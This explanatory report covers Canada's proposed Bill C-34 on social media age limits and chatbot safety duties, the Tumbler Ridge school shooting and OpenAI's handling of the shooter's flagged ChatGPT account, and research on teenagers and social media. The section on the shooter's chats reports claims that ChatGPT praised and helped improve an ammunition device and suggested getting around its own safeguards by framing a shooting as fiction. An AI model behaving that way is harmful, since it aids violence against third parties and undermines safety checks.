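# Canada's proposed age limits on social media and AI chatbots

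## How Canada came to consider age limits, and where the bill stands

Canada's federal Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, would require designated social media services to prevent people under 16 from holding accounts. A service could get an exemption from this limit by satisfying a new regulator, the Digital Safety Commission, that its safeguards for children are adequate. The bill would also impose safety duties on AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, but it sets no age limit for them.

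Marc Miller, the Minister of Canadian Identity and Culture, introduced the bill on 10 June 2026. It is not yet law. On 5 December, the House of Commons heritage committee had one more day of public testimony to hear on the bill, with amendments to follow in the new year, according to the policy blogger Howard Law in *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026).

In April, members of the governing Liberal Party voted to ask the government for a minimum age of 16 on both social media and chatbots. The government took up the proposal for social media but not for chatbots.

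### Two resolutions in Montreal

The Liberal Party of Canada had 24 policy resolutions on the agenda at its convention in Montreal from 9 to 11 April. On the last day, it adopted both resolutions about children and technology. The texts are in the party's convention booklet, *2026 Open Policy Process* (2026).

Rachel Bendayan, the member of Parliament (MP) for Outremont in Montreal, wrote Resolution 74312, "Protecting Canadian Youth from Social Media Harms", and the party's national caucus and Quebec wing sponsored it. In it, the party urges the government to set "a minimum age of sixteen for creating social media accounts" and to make platforms responsible for keeping younger users out. Platforms would need effective age assurance (any method of finding out a user's age), and the government would decide which platforms the rule covers. A digital safety body would audit them and impose penalties.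 Industry would get time to prepare, and a review would follow within two years.

Resolution 24360, "Restricting Access to AI and Chatbots for Children and Teens", was written by Steve La Barbera, came from the Quebec wing alone, and is much blunter. It calls for an age restriction of 16 on "all AI chatbots and other potentially harmful forms of AI interaction", and lists ChatGPT, Character.AI, Nomi, Replika and Janitor AI. It exempts only customer-service bots at businesses such as airlines, telecom companies and shops, provided users can get copies of their conversations. It proposes no regulator and sets no standard for age checks. It covers technology that can carry on a discussion or give "advice", a description that also fits the assistants now inside search engines and office software. It also restricts all access, not just accounts as the social media text does, so it would apply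 to a child who types a question into a chatbot without signing in.

Neither resolution binds the government. A majority vote at the convention makes a proposal official party policy, but cabinet can choose not to act on it. For example, a 2014 resolution on electoral reform became party policy and then a campaign promise, which Prime Minister Justin Trudeau abandoned, according to rdnewsNOW's *Liberals to debate age restrictions on social media, AI chatbots* (2026).

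Bendayan argued that prolonged use harms young people's mental health and that companies should stop offering young children technologies that are addictive by design. CKPG Today's *Liberals adopt policy to restrict kids from social media* (2026) reported that she was surprised by how many teenagers supported her, partly because they felt they had no choice but to be on social media. This is an argument about collective action, since a teenager who quits alone loses touch with friends, and a rule that takes the whole age group off at once prevents that. Narcity's *Liberals to debate social media age restrictions* (2026) recorded her response to the objection that children would get around the rule, which was that plenty of people don't wear seat belts and the law should still try to make them. The comparison fits poorly with the first argument, because a seat belt protects its wearer whatever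 other drivers do, while a teenager who feels forced onto social media gains only if most of their friends leave too.

Opponents on the floor included Carter Scott, a 17-year-old at his first convention. He told reporters that young people had no chance to join the debate and that he did not trust platforms with the government IDs or face scans that an age check might require.

The idea of an age limit predated the convention. Jonathan Nuss, a Montreal lawyer who heads the Liberal riding association (the local party branch) in Outremont, had pushed for the social media resolution, comparing the platforms with alcohol and cigarettes. But in January the Globe and Mail had reported, from confidential sources, that the government was quietly working on a similar policy for children under 14. In March Prime Minister Mark Carney said in Tokyo that an age limit merited "an open and considered debate"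 and that he had no settled view. Manitoba and Ontario had also signalled support for an under-16 limit (Centre for Free Expression, 2026). The vote in Montreal gave the government political cover for a policy it was already considering, and backed a higher age limit than the one reported in January.

### Miller's answer, and the bill that failed before

Miller responded on 15 April, telling reporters in Ottawa that the government was "very seriously" considering a social media ban for children, as Karadeglija reported in *Ottawa ‘very seriously’ considering social media ban for kids, minister says* (2026). He said a ban or moratorium "can be an important element, but it can't be the only one", because online harms do not end when a person turns 15, 16 or 17. He also granted that a ban was perhaps politically "convenient", but said the policy had to be right as well.

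News reports differed on how far the statement applied to chatbots. A Bloomberg story, which ran as The Star's *Canada is mulling age restrictions on AI chatbots and social media*, opened with the claim that Miller was "seriously" considering a ban or moratorium on both technologies. Karadeglija reported that he was leaving the chatbot question to an expert group. The quotations that appear in both reports are about social media, and even in the Bloomberg version Miller said chatbots were more complex to regulate. He seems to have been keen on an age limit for social media and undecided about one for chatbots. He was considering chatbots at all largely because OpenAI had disclosed that the suspect in the mass shooting at Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, had discussed gun violence with ChatGPT months earlier.

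His insistence on "not the only one" follows an earlier attempt to regulate online platforms. Trudeau's government introduced Bill C-63, the Online Harms Act, which would have created a regulator and required social media companies to submit plans for reducing users' exposure to seven types of harmful content, but it set no minimum age. The bill also included stiffer criminal sentences for hate-related crimes, which civil liberties advocates called draconian. According to *Liberals look at banning social media for minors as ‘important element’* (Taylor, 2026), even supporters of the platform rules urged the government to split the bill. The government agreed only late, and C-63 died in Parliament.

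Miller blamed the failure partly on the Liberals' lack of a majority at the time. In April, Don Davies of the New Democratic Party (NDP) said that bills on online harms fail when governments add other measures to them.

To prepare the new bill, Miller recalled the Expert Advisory Group on Online Safety, which had advised on the earlier one. The group sat from March to May 2026 to advise on "new and emerging issues" (Government of Canada, 2026), and C-34 followed within weeks. The digital rights group OpenMedia found in *The Safe Social Media Act needs major fixes* (2026) that C-34 reuses much of the first part of C-63. *Canada's Digital Safety Act* (2026), a memo by the law firm Blakes, lists the same seven categories of harmful content. The government added the account limit and the chatbot duties to these older provisions.

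Much of Bendayan's resolution also appears in the bill, including the age limit, the focus on accounts, the burden on platforms, the power to choose which services the rule covers and the new regulator. The bill's exemption is not in her resolution.

### From first reading to regulations

A federal bill becomes law when the elected House of Commons and the appointed Senate both pass it in identical form and it receives royal assent. The Parliament of Canada's *C-34, 45th Parliament, 1st session* (2026) lists the House stages as first reading, second reading, committee, report stage and third reading.

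Bill C-34 had its first reading, a formal introduction without debate, on 10 June. The House was scheduled to break for the summer on 19 June and return on 21 September, which explains most of the gap that followed. On 19 October the government published its Charter Statement, in which the Justice Minister explains how the bill may affect rights under the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms, the part of the constitution that protects freedom of expression and other rights. The government considers the account limit consistent with the Charter, but no court has ruled on it.

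At second reading, MPs debate a bill's principle and decide whether to send it to a committee. That debate took up three days in late October, and Liberal speakers described their own bill in different ways. Kevin Lamoureux called it "a ban on social media content for children under the age of 16". Michael Coteau said that simply banning social media would not work, and Brendan Hanley spoke of an "earned exemption model". Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa and probably the bill's most persistent critic, quotes all three in *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* (2026) and takes the differences as a sign of confusion. They can also be read more charitably, since the bill begins as a ban and then allows exemptions. But Lamoureux's description is wrong on either reading, because the limit applies to accounts, not content.

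A bill can change most at the committee stage, where members hear witnesses, then go through the text clause by clause and vote on amendments. The heritage committee planned at least 16 hours of hearings, starting the week of 16 November, and Miller appeared on 1 December.

This committee had published its own study of influencers, social media and children in June, with 13 recommendations, including a legally enforceable duty of care, an independent regulator and the coverage of chatbots. According to *The Wrong Ban* (Geist, 2026), the committee considered banning both targeted advertising to children and underage access to social media, but recommended only the advertising ban. In its October reply, the government endorsed many of the recommendations but declined the advertising ban, while C-34 went ahead with an age limit on social media, which the committee had not recommended.

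Witnesses have asked for changes of very different sizes:

- Emily Laidlaw, a legal scholar at the University of Calgary, would keep the account limit but delay it until the Commission can judge applications for exemption. By Law's account she also wants the bill to list what a digital safety plan must deal with, including addictive design and recommender systems. (The plan is the public report in which a service states its risks and safeguards.)
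- Geist would take the account limit out. In the testimony he published as *Fixing the Safe Social Media Act* (2026), he proposed writing safety standards into the Act first and restricting younger users' access only on platforms that fail them.
- OpenMedia asked for a more independent Commission, protection of rights within the safety plans, and a rethink of the age checks, as Schuler reported in *OpenMedia to CHPC*.

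In June, Miller said he had deliberately left gaming platforms out of the bill because social media is not their main business and covering them would intrude on private messages. By 1 December he was considering adding them, Collins reported in *Miller considering amending C-34 to include video game platforms* (2026). Some young people had wanted this from the start. Aany Vital Ramos, a 17-year-old student, told Griffin in *‘Waiting too long’* (2026) that many people her age who want protection are on Roblox and Discord.

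After the committee reports, the whole House can consider further amendments before its final vote at third reading. The bill then goes through three readings in the Senate, and if senators change the text, it has to return to the House.

Even after royal assent, much would remain undecided. Canadian statutes often set out a framework and let cabinet (formally the Governor in Council) fill in the details by regulation. Regulations are legally binding, but Parliament does not vote on each one. Geist counts 50 key decisions that C-34 leaves for later, 19 to cabinet and 31 to the Commission, including which platforms the age limit applies to and what safeguards would earn an exemption. The Conservative MP Jacob Mantle told the House that, by the government's own estimates, the regulator would need 12 to 18 months or more before it could make rules or give guidance. If that period starts at royal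 assent, a bill passed by the summer of 2027 would have its rules in mid-2028 at the earliest. The account limit itself could start before then, which is why Laidlaw wants the delay. Collins reported in November that the federal budget put the cost of the regulator at $176 million over five years.

### Where the parties stand

The Liberals can pass the bill alone. Three by-election wins on 13 April and five MPs who crossed the floor gave Carney the majority that Trudeau lacked when C-63 failed. On 15 April, Miller still said he needed support from other parties. He told the committee in December that he was "open to amendments". Law, who is broadly sympathetic to the bill, discounts this, arguing that ministers always say it and rarely mean it.

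The Conservatives have not ruled out an age limit. Their leader, Pierre Poilievre, said in March that the party would have to study the question, and in April the Ontario MP Michael Barrett said that age restrictions should "absolutely" be considered, while stressing the role of parents. When the bill came out, Karadeglija reported in *NDP, Conservatives still mulling stance on online harms bill* (2026) that a party spokesperson said the Conservatives would look at whether it adequately protects children and safeguards privacy. By October their speakers were focusing on how the limit would work. Mantle objected that millions of Canadians would have to prove their age to services that might later be exempt, and Tamara Kronis that the bill sets no expiry date for supposedly temporary restrictions. A party could hold these objections and still vote for some kind of limit. The Conservatives object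 most strongly to the bill's definition of hate. They want the criminal-law standard of "intense and extreme" speech instead of the civil standard of "fomenting vilification and detestation", to which the government's obvious reply is that C-34 would not send anyone to jail.

In October, the Bloc Québécois, which runs candidates only in Quebec, joined the Conservatives in calling for more transparency about the regulator, according to Collins. Law expects both parties to propose amendments. NDP leader Avi Lewis said in June that his party was looking at whether the bill deals with the root causes of harms such as misinformation and sexual exploitation. The party had not taken a side at that point.

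No party, then, has built its case on defending teenagers' access to social media. Public opinion probably has something to do with that.

### What the polls measure

An online Angus Reid poll in March found that as many as three-quarters of Canadians supported a full ban on social media use for people under 16. The respondents were not a random sample, so the result has no margin of error. In May, a survey by the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, a research centre at McGill University, found 84% support for age-appropriate design, 82% for liability, 76% for bans "whether as temporary or permanent measures", and 72% for a regulator able to impose monetary penalties. *Understanding Social Media Bans and Bill C34’s Proposed “Pause”* (Laidlaw, 2026) reports these percentages without the sample size or the exact questions, so small gaps between them deserve little weight.

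In both surveys, about three in four people accept a ban, though they may not prefer it to other measures. Laidlaw cites the researcher Sara Grimes, who observed that in the detailed results of one of the most frequently cited surveys, a ban is the least popular option, behind measures such as time limits and usage reports.

These findings are compatible because the questions measure different things. The May percentages add up to far more than 100, so respondents could evidently back several measures. If the same people answered every question, at least 60% must have supported both age-appropriate design and a ban. A parent in that group might prefer safer platforms but accept a ban if platforms did not become safer. Without changing their mind, that parent could support a ban when asked about it alone and rank it below design when asked to compare the options.

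Angus Reid's question was about *use*, while C-34 restricts accounts, so a 15-year-old could still watch videos without one. The May figure combines support for temporary and permanent bans, so it doesn't show how many people want a ban that ends when a platform becomes safer, as C-34's is designed to do, and how many want children off social media until 16 whatever the platforms do.

On 19 November, Collins's paper, The Wire Report, covered a poll in which Canadians supported a social media ban for youth but did not want to give digital IDs to big tech companies. To keep 15-year-olds out, a service has to check adults' ages too. Most adults might never have to show a document, since Law expects platforms to accept them as adults based on their search and posting history. But respondents who support a ban and don't want to hand over ID agree with the aim of C-34 while objecting to one of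 the main ways of carrying it out. Neither the March nor the May figure shows how many people would still support the account limit if the question mentioned the age check.

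## The Tumbler Ridge shooting and ChatGPT

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a mining town of about 2,400 in northern British Columbia. She shot her mother and younger half-brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and finally herself. It was Canada's deadliest school shooting since 1989. Within two weeks, OpenAI disclosed that it had banned her from ChatGPT eight months before the shooting, after conversations about gun violence, but had not told the police.

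### What OpenAI knew in June 2025

In June 2025, OpenAI's abuse detection efforts flagged the shooter's ChatGPT account for "furtherance of violent activities", according to the Associated Press' *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago* (2026). The flagged conversations described scenarios of gun violence, according to CIPPIC, a technology law clinic at the University of Ottawa. Employees reviewed the account, and the company considered referring it to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), the national force that also polices Tumbler Ridge. It decided not to because the activity did not show an "imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others", the standard that Geist quotes in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (2026).

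A threat has to be imminent and credible to meet that standard. If someone describes shootings for days without mentioning a date or a place, the threat could fail to count as imminent, however serious the person is. The attack came eight months later, so OpenAI may have been right that nothing was imminent in June. If so, the fault lies more in the threshold than in how staff applied it.

The people suing OpenAI claim that two of its employees who reviewed the account believed the threat was credible and recommended contacting Canadian authorities, as McIntyre reported in *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits* (2026). British Columbia alleges that the company's leadership refused that advice. No court has tested either claim.

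The ban itself achieved little, because Van Rootselaar opened a second account and carried on.

### Would an age limit have applied?

Van Rootselaar was 17, about two months short of her 18th birthday, when OpenAI flagged her ChatGPT account. A minimum age of 16, like the one Liberal members voted for in April, would have stopped applying to her when she turned 16 in August 2023. C-34's account limit would not have covered her either, even if it extended to chatbots.

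A minimum age of 18 would have covered the shooter's first ChatGPT account. Enforcing the limit might not have required an ID check, since a judge in the lawsuits described her as someone "who identified herself as a minor" to ChatGPT. But she turned 18 in August 2025, six months before the attack, and could then have signed up legally.

So the case that put chatbots on the government's agenda is a poor argument for an age limit of 16, and a better one for rules on how chatbots treat users who show signs of being young or in distress. C-34 defines a child as anyone under 18, so its general duty to build child protections into a service would have covered her in June 2025.

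### What ministers demanded and what OpenAI changed

Artificial Intelligence Minister Evan Solomon summoned OpenAI's safety team to Ottawa on 24 February. Justice Minister Sean Fraser said afterwards that ministers expected changes and that "if they're not forthcoming very quickly, the government's going to be making changes". The business news outlet The Logic reported that ministers had two planned bills in mind, one on privacy and one on online harms.

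On the same day, Taylor Owen and Helen Hayes of McGill's Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy sent Solomon and Miller a memo urging them to include chatbots in the online harms bill. In June, the government did roughly what the title of Owen and Hayes' *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* (2026) describes.

OpenAI replied two days later in a letter from Ann O’Leary (2026), its vice president of global policy, copied to Miller. According to The Logic, she disclosed the second account, promised to root out other attempts to evade the company's safety protocols, and said OpenAI would connect users with local helplines. She also offered to work with the government and industry on best practices for police referrals, including how to treat young users.

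In early March, Solomon also asked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to have the company review every message it had flagged in the past year and reconsider whether each should go to the RCMP, as Osman reported in *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (2026). The request was remarkable because users had written those messages under the old threshold and no new law was in place.

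In the spring, Altman wrote to the people of Tumbler Ridge that he was "deeply sorry" OpenAI had not alerted the police. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", the German broadcaster DW reported.

### The lawsuits and investigations

Victims' families began suing OpenAI in California in April. *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting* (Chiang, 2026) reported that they had filed seven suits by September, when new plaintiffs, including teachers and students at the school, filed 30 more. Eby blamed OpenAI for the new suits, saying it had walked away from mediation, according to *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (The Canadian Press, 2026). The province filed its own suit on 21 September, and by November there were 41 suits, including one from the local school district.

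OpenAI first argued that the cases belonged in British Columbia, where many of the witnesses and records are. The individual plaintiffs replied that nearly everyone involved in reviewing the account worked in California. In November the company asked the court to dismiss all the suits, arguing that it had no duty to warn the police and that the First Amendment, which protects free speech in the US, covers conversations with a chatbot as it covers books and video games. It was still seeking dismissal on 7 December.

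On 3 December, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ruled for the plaintiffs and ordered that Van Rootselaar's chat logs be released on 8 December. She held back conversations about weapons and explosives while the parties work out how to seal them. OpenAI had objected to the release, citing British Columbia's privacy law, the RCMP investigation and a US law on stored communications. According to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026), Corley noted that neither the RCMP nor the province had asked for sealing, and that the province opposed it. OpenAI had earlier refused to give the province the logs, as Weichel reported in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* (2026).

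The RCMP investigation continues. In October, US prosecutors charged a man in Washington state with conspiracy to murder, alleging that he knew about the plan, sent money and agreed to broadcast the attack.

On 6 May, Canada's federal privacy commissioner and three provincial counterparts also published findings on OpenAI. *Joint investigation by Canadian privacy regulators into OpenAI's ChatGPT* (Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, 2026) examines how the company collected and used personal information to develop ChatGPT. The regulators found several problems with OpenAI's early practices, which the company has since taken steps to fix. The investigation was not a response to the shooting and did not deal with when a company should pass a user's conversations to the police.

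### What users type and what the chatbot answers

The lawsuits concern both what Van Rootselaar typed into ChatGPT, which OpenAI's staff read and did not pass on, and what ChatGPT wrote back. Public debate in February was almost entirely about Van Rootselaar's messages and how OpenAI handled them, because nobody outside the company had seen ChatGPT's replies.

In the fall, the US magazine Mother Jones published two articles on the conversations. It reported that ChatGPT had called an ammunition device she made "super cute," advised her on improving it, and suggested ways around its own safeguards, such as presenting a mass shooting as fiction. The November article relies on several unnamed sources.

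OpenAI accuses the plaintiffs of quoting the logs selectively. It says ChatGPT refused her requests more than 1,800 times and suggested professional help more than 500 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), a blog post that relays a TechCrunch report. Both accounts can be true, since a count of refusals doesn't show what ChatGPT wrote in its other replies. The count also makes OpenAI's position on the first complaint more awkward, because 1,800 refusals for one user are a lot of warning, though some may have had nothing to do with violence.

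A law can address either complaint, but the consequences for ordinary users are very different. A company required to report dangerous users has to scan what everybody types, let staff read the conversations the software flags, work out who and where the user is, and send that information to the police. Most of the people it examines will have done nothing wrong. Many will have been writing fiction, venting, or describing frightening thoughts they don't intend to act on. If they learn that such conversations can lead to a police visit, some will stop having them, including people the chatbot might have steered towards help.

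A duty over the chatbot's answers regulates a product. A regulator can send test prompts, count how often the chatbot gives dangerous help, and order the company to fix it, without learning any user's name. To answer safely, the chatbot may have to infer that a user is 17 and in distress, but it already processes each message in order to reply, and nothing needs to leave the conversation. Rules on answers can limit access to information, because a chatbot that refuses too readily is less useful to a crime novelist or a historian, but they don't require surveillance of users.

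### Should reporting be mandatory?

British Columbia argued in its lawsuit that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy." The argument is stronger because neither OpenAI nor the police had all the relevant information. Officers had visited the family home several times over mental health concerns, most recently in spring 2025. They had also seized guns from the home at some point in the previous two years and later returned them to their lawful owner. OpenAI presumably didn't know about the visits or the guns, and the police didn't know about the violent conversations with ChatGPT.

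It is uncertain what a call to the police would have achieved, because they already had reasons to worry about this household and had still given the guns back.

California requires psychotherapists to protect people whom their patients threaten, and Mark Stacey, whose wife was killed at the school, argues that ChatGPT played a therapist's role for some users, including Van Rootselaar. OpenAI replies that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist. That may well win in court, but it doesn't settle what the law should be. A better objection is that a therapist assesses one patient they know, while a chatbot company has to find a few dangerous people among an enormous number of strangers.

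Suppose ten in a million users are planning an attack, and a system catches nine of them but wrongly flags one in every thousand of the others. The police would get about 1,009 reports, of which 1,000 would be about harmless people. Human reviewers can reduce the number of false reports, but a company has little reason to let them if it faces penalties for missing an attacker and none for reporting an innocent person.

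Supporters can answer that OpenAI already scans conversations, so the surveillance exists whether or not anyone reports the results. They can add that leaving the decision to the company means trusting a business to report its own customers. A narrow duty, covering only threats that a company's own reviewers have judged credible, would address much of the privacy objection. If the plaintiffs' account is right, it would also have covered this case. But a company could avoid the duty by reviewing fewer conversations.

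Soon after the shooting, Geist preferred transparency about companies' practices to mandatory police reporting. C-34 comes close to his position on this point, which it rarely does elsewhere.

### What C-34 requires

Ministers had threatened to legislate if OpenAI did not change. Their bill, the House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), sets out chatbot operators' duties in sections 48 to 58 but does not require them to notify the police. Separate crisis measures would direct a user who expresses an intention to kill or seriously hurt someone to human help, without requiring a report.

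The bill instead requires disclosure. An operator's digital safety plan must describe "the criteria and processes, if any" that it uses to decide whether to notify the RCMP or another police force about a user who may kill or seriously injure someone. If the operator has notified police, it must also report how many times, which agencies and in what circumstances. Because of the words "if any", a company with no criteria can comply by reporting that it has none.

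The public would see less than the Commission. The published plan must leave out the circumstances of each notification and anything else about notifications that could prejudice an investigation. A reader might learn that a company reported 40 users to the RCMP in a year, but not what any of them had written. Operators may also withhold confidential technical or commercial information, and a company could try to use that exception to keep its detailed criteria private.

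Section 17 goes a little further by requiring the Commission to issue guidelines on when an operator "should" notify the RCMP, what information to hand over and how. The threshold is "reasonable grounds to suspect" a risk that someone will cause death or serious bodily harm to another person. This is much lower than the threshold OpenAI used in June 2025, because the risk need not be imminent and suspicion is enough. Van Rootselaar's first account could plausibly have met it. But the bill does not require operators to follow the guidelines. They might still matter in a future negligence case, where a plaintiff could ask why a company ignored them.

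Regulations could also create a binding reporting duty later, without a new vote in Parliament. Section 52 requires chatbot operators to implement "any measures" that regulations set out for situations in which a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously harm someone. On its face, that wording is broad enough to include calling the police. The word "should" in section 17 suggests that the drafters did not intend this, but MPs who want to require reporting, or to rule it out, have a reason to settle the point at the committee stage.

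Any reporting rule also depends on a company noticing the threat. Under section 12, the bill does not require operators to search proactively for harmful content. OpenAI found Van Rootselaar's account by searching voluntarily, and a competitor that searched less would find fewer threats to report.

Section 11 of C-34 exempts private messaging on social media from the operator's duties, but it contains no such exemption for chatbots. US prosecutors allege that, from November 2025 until the day of the attack, Van Rootselaar discussed her preparations in Discord direct messages with the man they charged. Under the bill, conversations with ChatGPT would have less protection from scrutiny than direct messages like these.

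## What studies find about teenagers, social media and chatbots

An age limit applies to every child under it, so the case for one depends on how social media affects ordinary users as well as on the worst incidents. Researchers largely agree that some young people suffer badly on these platforms, but they disagree about whether ordinary use makes teenagers depressed or anxious, and by how much. Research on chatbots is far newer, and much of it concerns adults.

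### Haidt's argument and his critics

The best-known advocate of age limits is Jonathan Haidt, a social psychologist at New York University, whose 2024 book *The Anxious Generation* blamed smartphones and social media for a decline in young people's mental health. In *Social media is harming adolescents*, Haidt and Rausch (2026) now separate two questions. The first is whether social media is safe for adolescents as they commonly use it, which in the United States means nearly five hours a day. The second is whether it helped cause the rise in teenage depression and anxiety in many Western countries during the 2010s. They concede that this historical claim is harder to prove. Legislators mostly need an answer to the safety question.

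Haidt and Rausch also separate direct harms, such as sexual extortion and bullying, from indirect ones, meaning depression or anxiety that develops gradually. Most of the academic dispute is about indirect harms.

Some of the evidence comes from natural experiments, such as comparisons of places that got fast internet at different times. In Germany, Italy, Spain and the US, mental health worsened after broadband arrived, mainly among the young and especially among girls and women. But broadband brought much more than social media. Facebook's staged arrival at US colleges between 2004 and 2006 is a better test of social media's effects. Symptoms of mental illness rose soon after it reached a campus, but Facebook was very different then, and the students using it were older than most teenagers.

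Rachel Bendayan told the Liberal convention that many teenagers are on social media because everyone else is. A study by Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues is decent evidence for this. The researchers asked US college students how much money they would want for giving up an app for a month. The average was $59 for TikTok and $47 for Instagram. When the students imagined most of their campus giving up the app too, the average fell below zero, meaning they would have paid to be rid of it.

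Haidt and Rausch ask readers to judge the evidence on the balance of probabilities, as in a civil trial, because they think a mistaken age limit would do little harm, since children would only have to wait until 16 for an account. This step seems weak, and much of their argument depends on it.

 

An age limit would deprive teenagers of some real benefits. Haidt and Rausch cite a Pew survey in which 74% of US teenagers said social media made them feel more connected to their friends' lives, and 52% said it made them feel more accepted or supported in tough times. They reply that teenagers would report benefits from alcohol too. Reported benefits don't show that social media is safe, but losing them still matters when weighing an age limit.

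Critics dispute the direction of the effect and its size. The psychologist Candice Odgers argued in Nature that young people who already have mental health problems use social media more, or differently, and that this explains the association. Jeff Hancock and colleagues pooled 226 studies and found a correlation of just 0.01 between social media use and overall wellbeing. Chris Ferguson pooled 27 experiments and found that the average benefit of cutting back was so small that it could have been zero.

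Haidt and Rausch answer that these averages combine things that should be analyzed separately. In Hancock's own data, the correlation was 0.13 for depression and 0.18 for anxiety. Their reply is fair, because those are the conditions at issue. Other researchers divided Ferguson's experiments by length and found that breaks of less than a week made people feel worse, while longer ones helped. That is plausible, because someone who has just quit may be irritable for a few days. But it is a riskier argument than the first, because anyone who divides 27 studies in enough ways will find one that produces a clear result.

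### Following the same children for years

A correlation measured at one time can't show whether social media makes teenagers unhappy or unhappy teenagers use it more. *Social Media Use and Depressive Symptoms During Early Adolescence* (Nagata, Otmar and colleagues, 2025) used four annual assessments of 11,876 American children, who were aged 9 or 10 at the start. It compared each child with their own usual level, which removes the effect of stable differences between families.

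When children used social media more than they usually did, their depressive symptoms tended to be slightly higher than usual a year later. The association was 0.07 standard deviations in one interval and 0.09 in the next (a standard deviation measures the typical spread of scores). It did not appear in the first interval, when the average child spent about seven minutes a day on social media. Higher symptoms did not predict more use later, which counts against Odgers's explanation. But parents rated the symptoms, and some other change in a child's life, such as a falling-out with friends, could have increased both use and distress.

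In the last year of the data, the plain correlation between daily social media use and depressive symptoms was 0.06, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Squaring it gives 0.0036, so use accounts for about 0.4% of the variation in symptoms between children. A parent can tell almost nothing about whether a child is depressed from heavy TikTok use alone.

Even a weak correlation can correspond to many children across a large population. If use and symptoms both follow a bell curve, about 11 in 100 children whose use is one standard deviation above average will be among the tenth of children with the most symptoms, compared with about 9 in 100 of those whose use is one standard deviation below average. That difference would be hard to notice in a classroom, but among a million heavier users it amounts to roughly 21,000 more children. Social media harmed those children only if the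 relationship is causal, which the correlation can't show. The figure is also a rough guide because actual use doesn't follow a bell curve, and many children barely use social media.

Qiqi Cheng and colleagues at the University of Manchester applied the same kind of statistical model to yearly surveys of 25,600 British pupils from 2021 to 2023, when the pupils were about 12 to 15. They found no effect of social media use on emotional difficulties a year later, for boys or girls. Two of the researchers then wrote that banning social media for under-16s was unlikely to affect teenagers' mental health in the long term.

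That goes further than their data. As the technology newsletter Platformer pointed out in *What a big study of teens says about social media*, an annual survey can miss a terrible few months between surveys, and hours of use don't show whether a girl was watching dance videos or pro-anorexia videos. An average across thousands of pupils can also hide serious harm to a few of them.

A third study may help to explain why the first two disagree. *The Effects of Social Media on Adolescent Mental Health* (Vijayakumar, Dashti and colleagues, 2026) tracked social media use among 1,195 young people in Melbourne from age 12 to 18. Among those who used social media for more than two hours a day, about six more in every 100 had high depressive symptoms a year later than among those who used it for less than an hour, with a plausible range of about three to ten. The difference was larger at 12 and 13,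 at about 11 per 100 girls and seven per 100 boys, and the effects were roughly half as big at later ages.

One possible reading is that the risk is concentrated in early adolescence, which Nagata's children were entering and many of Cheng's pupils were leaving, but several earlier long-term studies found no difference by age. Four in five participants in the Melbourne study had some missing data, and the study measured use between 2014 and 2021. It also had too few non-users to separate them from light users, so it provides little evidence about the effect of having no social media at all.

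### What happens when people cut back

Experiments test cause more directly. *Reducing Social Media Use Decreases Depression Symptoms* (May, Malouff and Meynadier, 2025) pooled ten trials, with 1,491 participants in total, that randomly assigned some people to cut down on social media or quit. Those people had fewer depressive symptoms than the rest, by a quarter of a standard deviation (plausible range 0.10 to 0.41). With an effect of that size, the average person who cut back would be doing better than about 60% of those who carried on as usual. A larger analysis of 32 trials, cited by Haidt and Rausch, put the effect on depression at 0.19 standard deviations.

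In one trial, half of 220 distressed people aged 17 to 25 limited social media to an hour a day for three weeks. Their depression, anxiety and sleep improved compared with the other half's. The result matters because doctors worry most about this group, but participants in such trials know whether they have been assigned to cut back, and those who expect it to help may report feeling better.

Calvert, Cipriani and colleagues (2025) reported in *Social Media Detox and Youth Mental Health* that depression symptoms fell by 24.8% in young adults after a week's break from social media. The study had no randomised control group, and several psychologists considered it of limited value for that reason, according to The Star's *Study finds mental health benefit to one-week social media break* (2025).

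Haidt and Rausch extrapolate from the trials that if young adults cut back on social media for two weeks, clinical depression could fall by about a third. Their arithmetic is correct. A gain of 0.22 standard deviations is about 1.5 points on the wellbeing scale they use, and raising everyone's score by that much would lift about a third of those below the cut-off for probable depression above it. But the calculation assumes that the most depressed people would gain as much as everyone else, and that a whole population would respond like volunteers in a trial.

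Few of the trials included anyone under 18, which is a more basic problem for an under-16 policy. One exception is a Danish trial in which families drastically cut their children's screen time for two weeks. According to testimony to the US Senate Commerce Committee, those children ended up with fewer emotional and behavioural difficulties than children who carried on as usual. The trial covered all leisure screen use, so it doesn't show the effect of social media alone.

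Britain's technology department (DSIT, 2026) published a pilot study of 309 families with teenagers aged 13 to 17. For a month, the teenagers tried a 15-minute daily limit on apps, a curfew from 9pm to 7am, or the removal of chosen social media apps. Participants described better sleep, wellbeing and family life. The UK government (2026) cautions that the study relies on interviews and cannot establish cause. The prime minister had already announced a social media ban a month before the findings came out.

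Trials that change one person's habits may also understate the benefit of a law that changes everyone's, if quitting alone cuts a teenager off from friends. *Effects of reducing screen media use on mental health, sleep, physical activity*, a Danish trial protocol published in May 2026, addresses this by randomising whole peer groups of young people. The trial's results should be more useful to Parliament than those of another trial with university students.

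### Harm by design and harm by criminals

Laidlaw distinguishes between harm caused by the platforms' business model and harm caused by criminals who exploit the platforms. In the first kind, the platform is working as intended, but a feed that the company designed to hold attention keeps a child from sleeping or shows them a stream of videos about dieting. In the second, an adult uses the platform to find a child and extort sexual images. Bullying by classmates doesn't fit neatly into either category.

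A longitudinal study isn't needed to show that sexual extortion harms its victims, so the useful questions are how often it happens and whether the platform made it easier. The former Meta employee Arturo Béjar led an internal survey in which 13% of Instagram users aged 13 to 15 reported unwanted sexual advances in the previous week. Snapchat received about 10,000 reports of sexual extortion a month in 2022.

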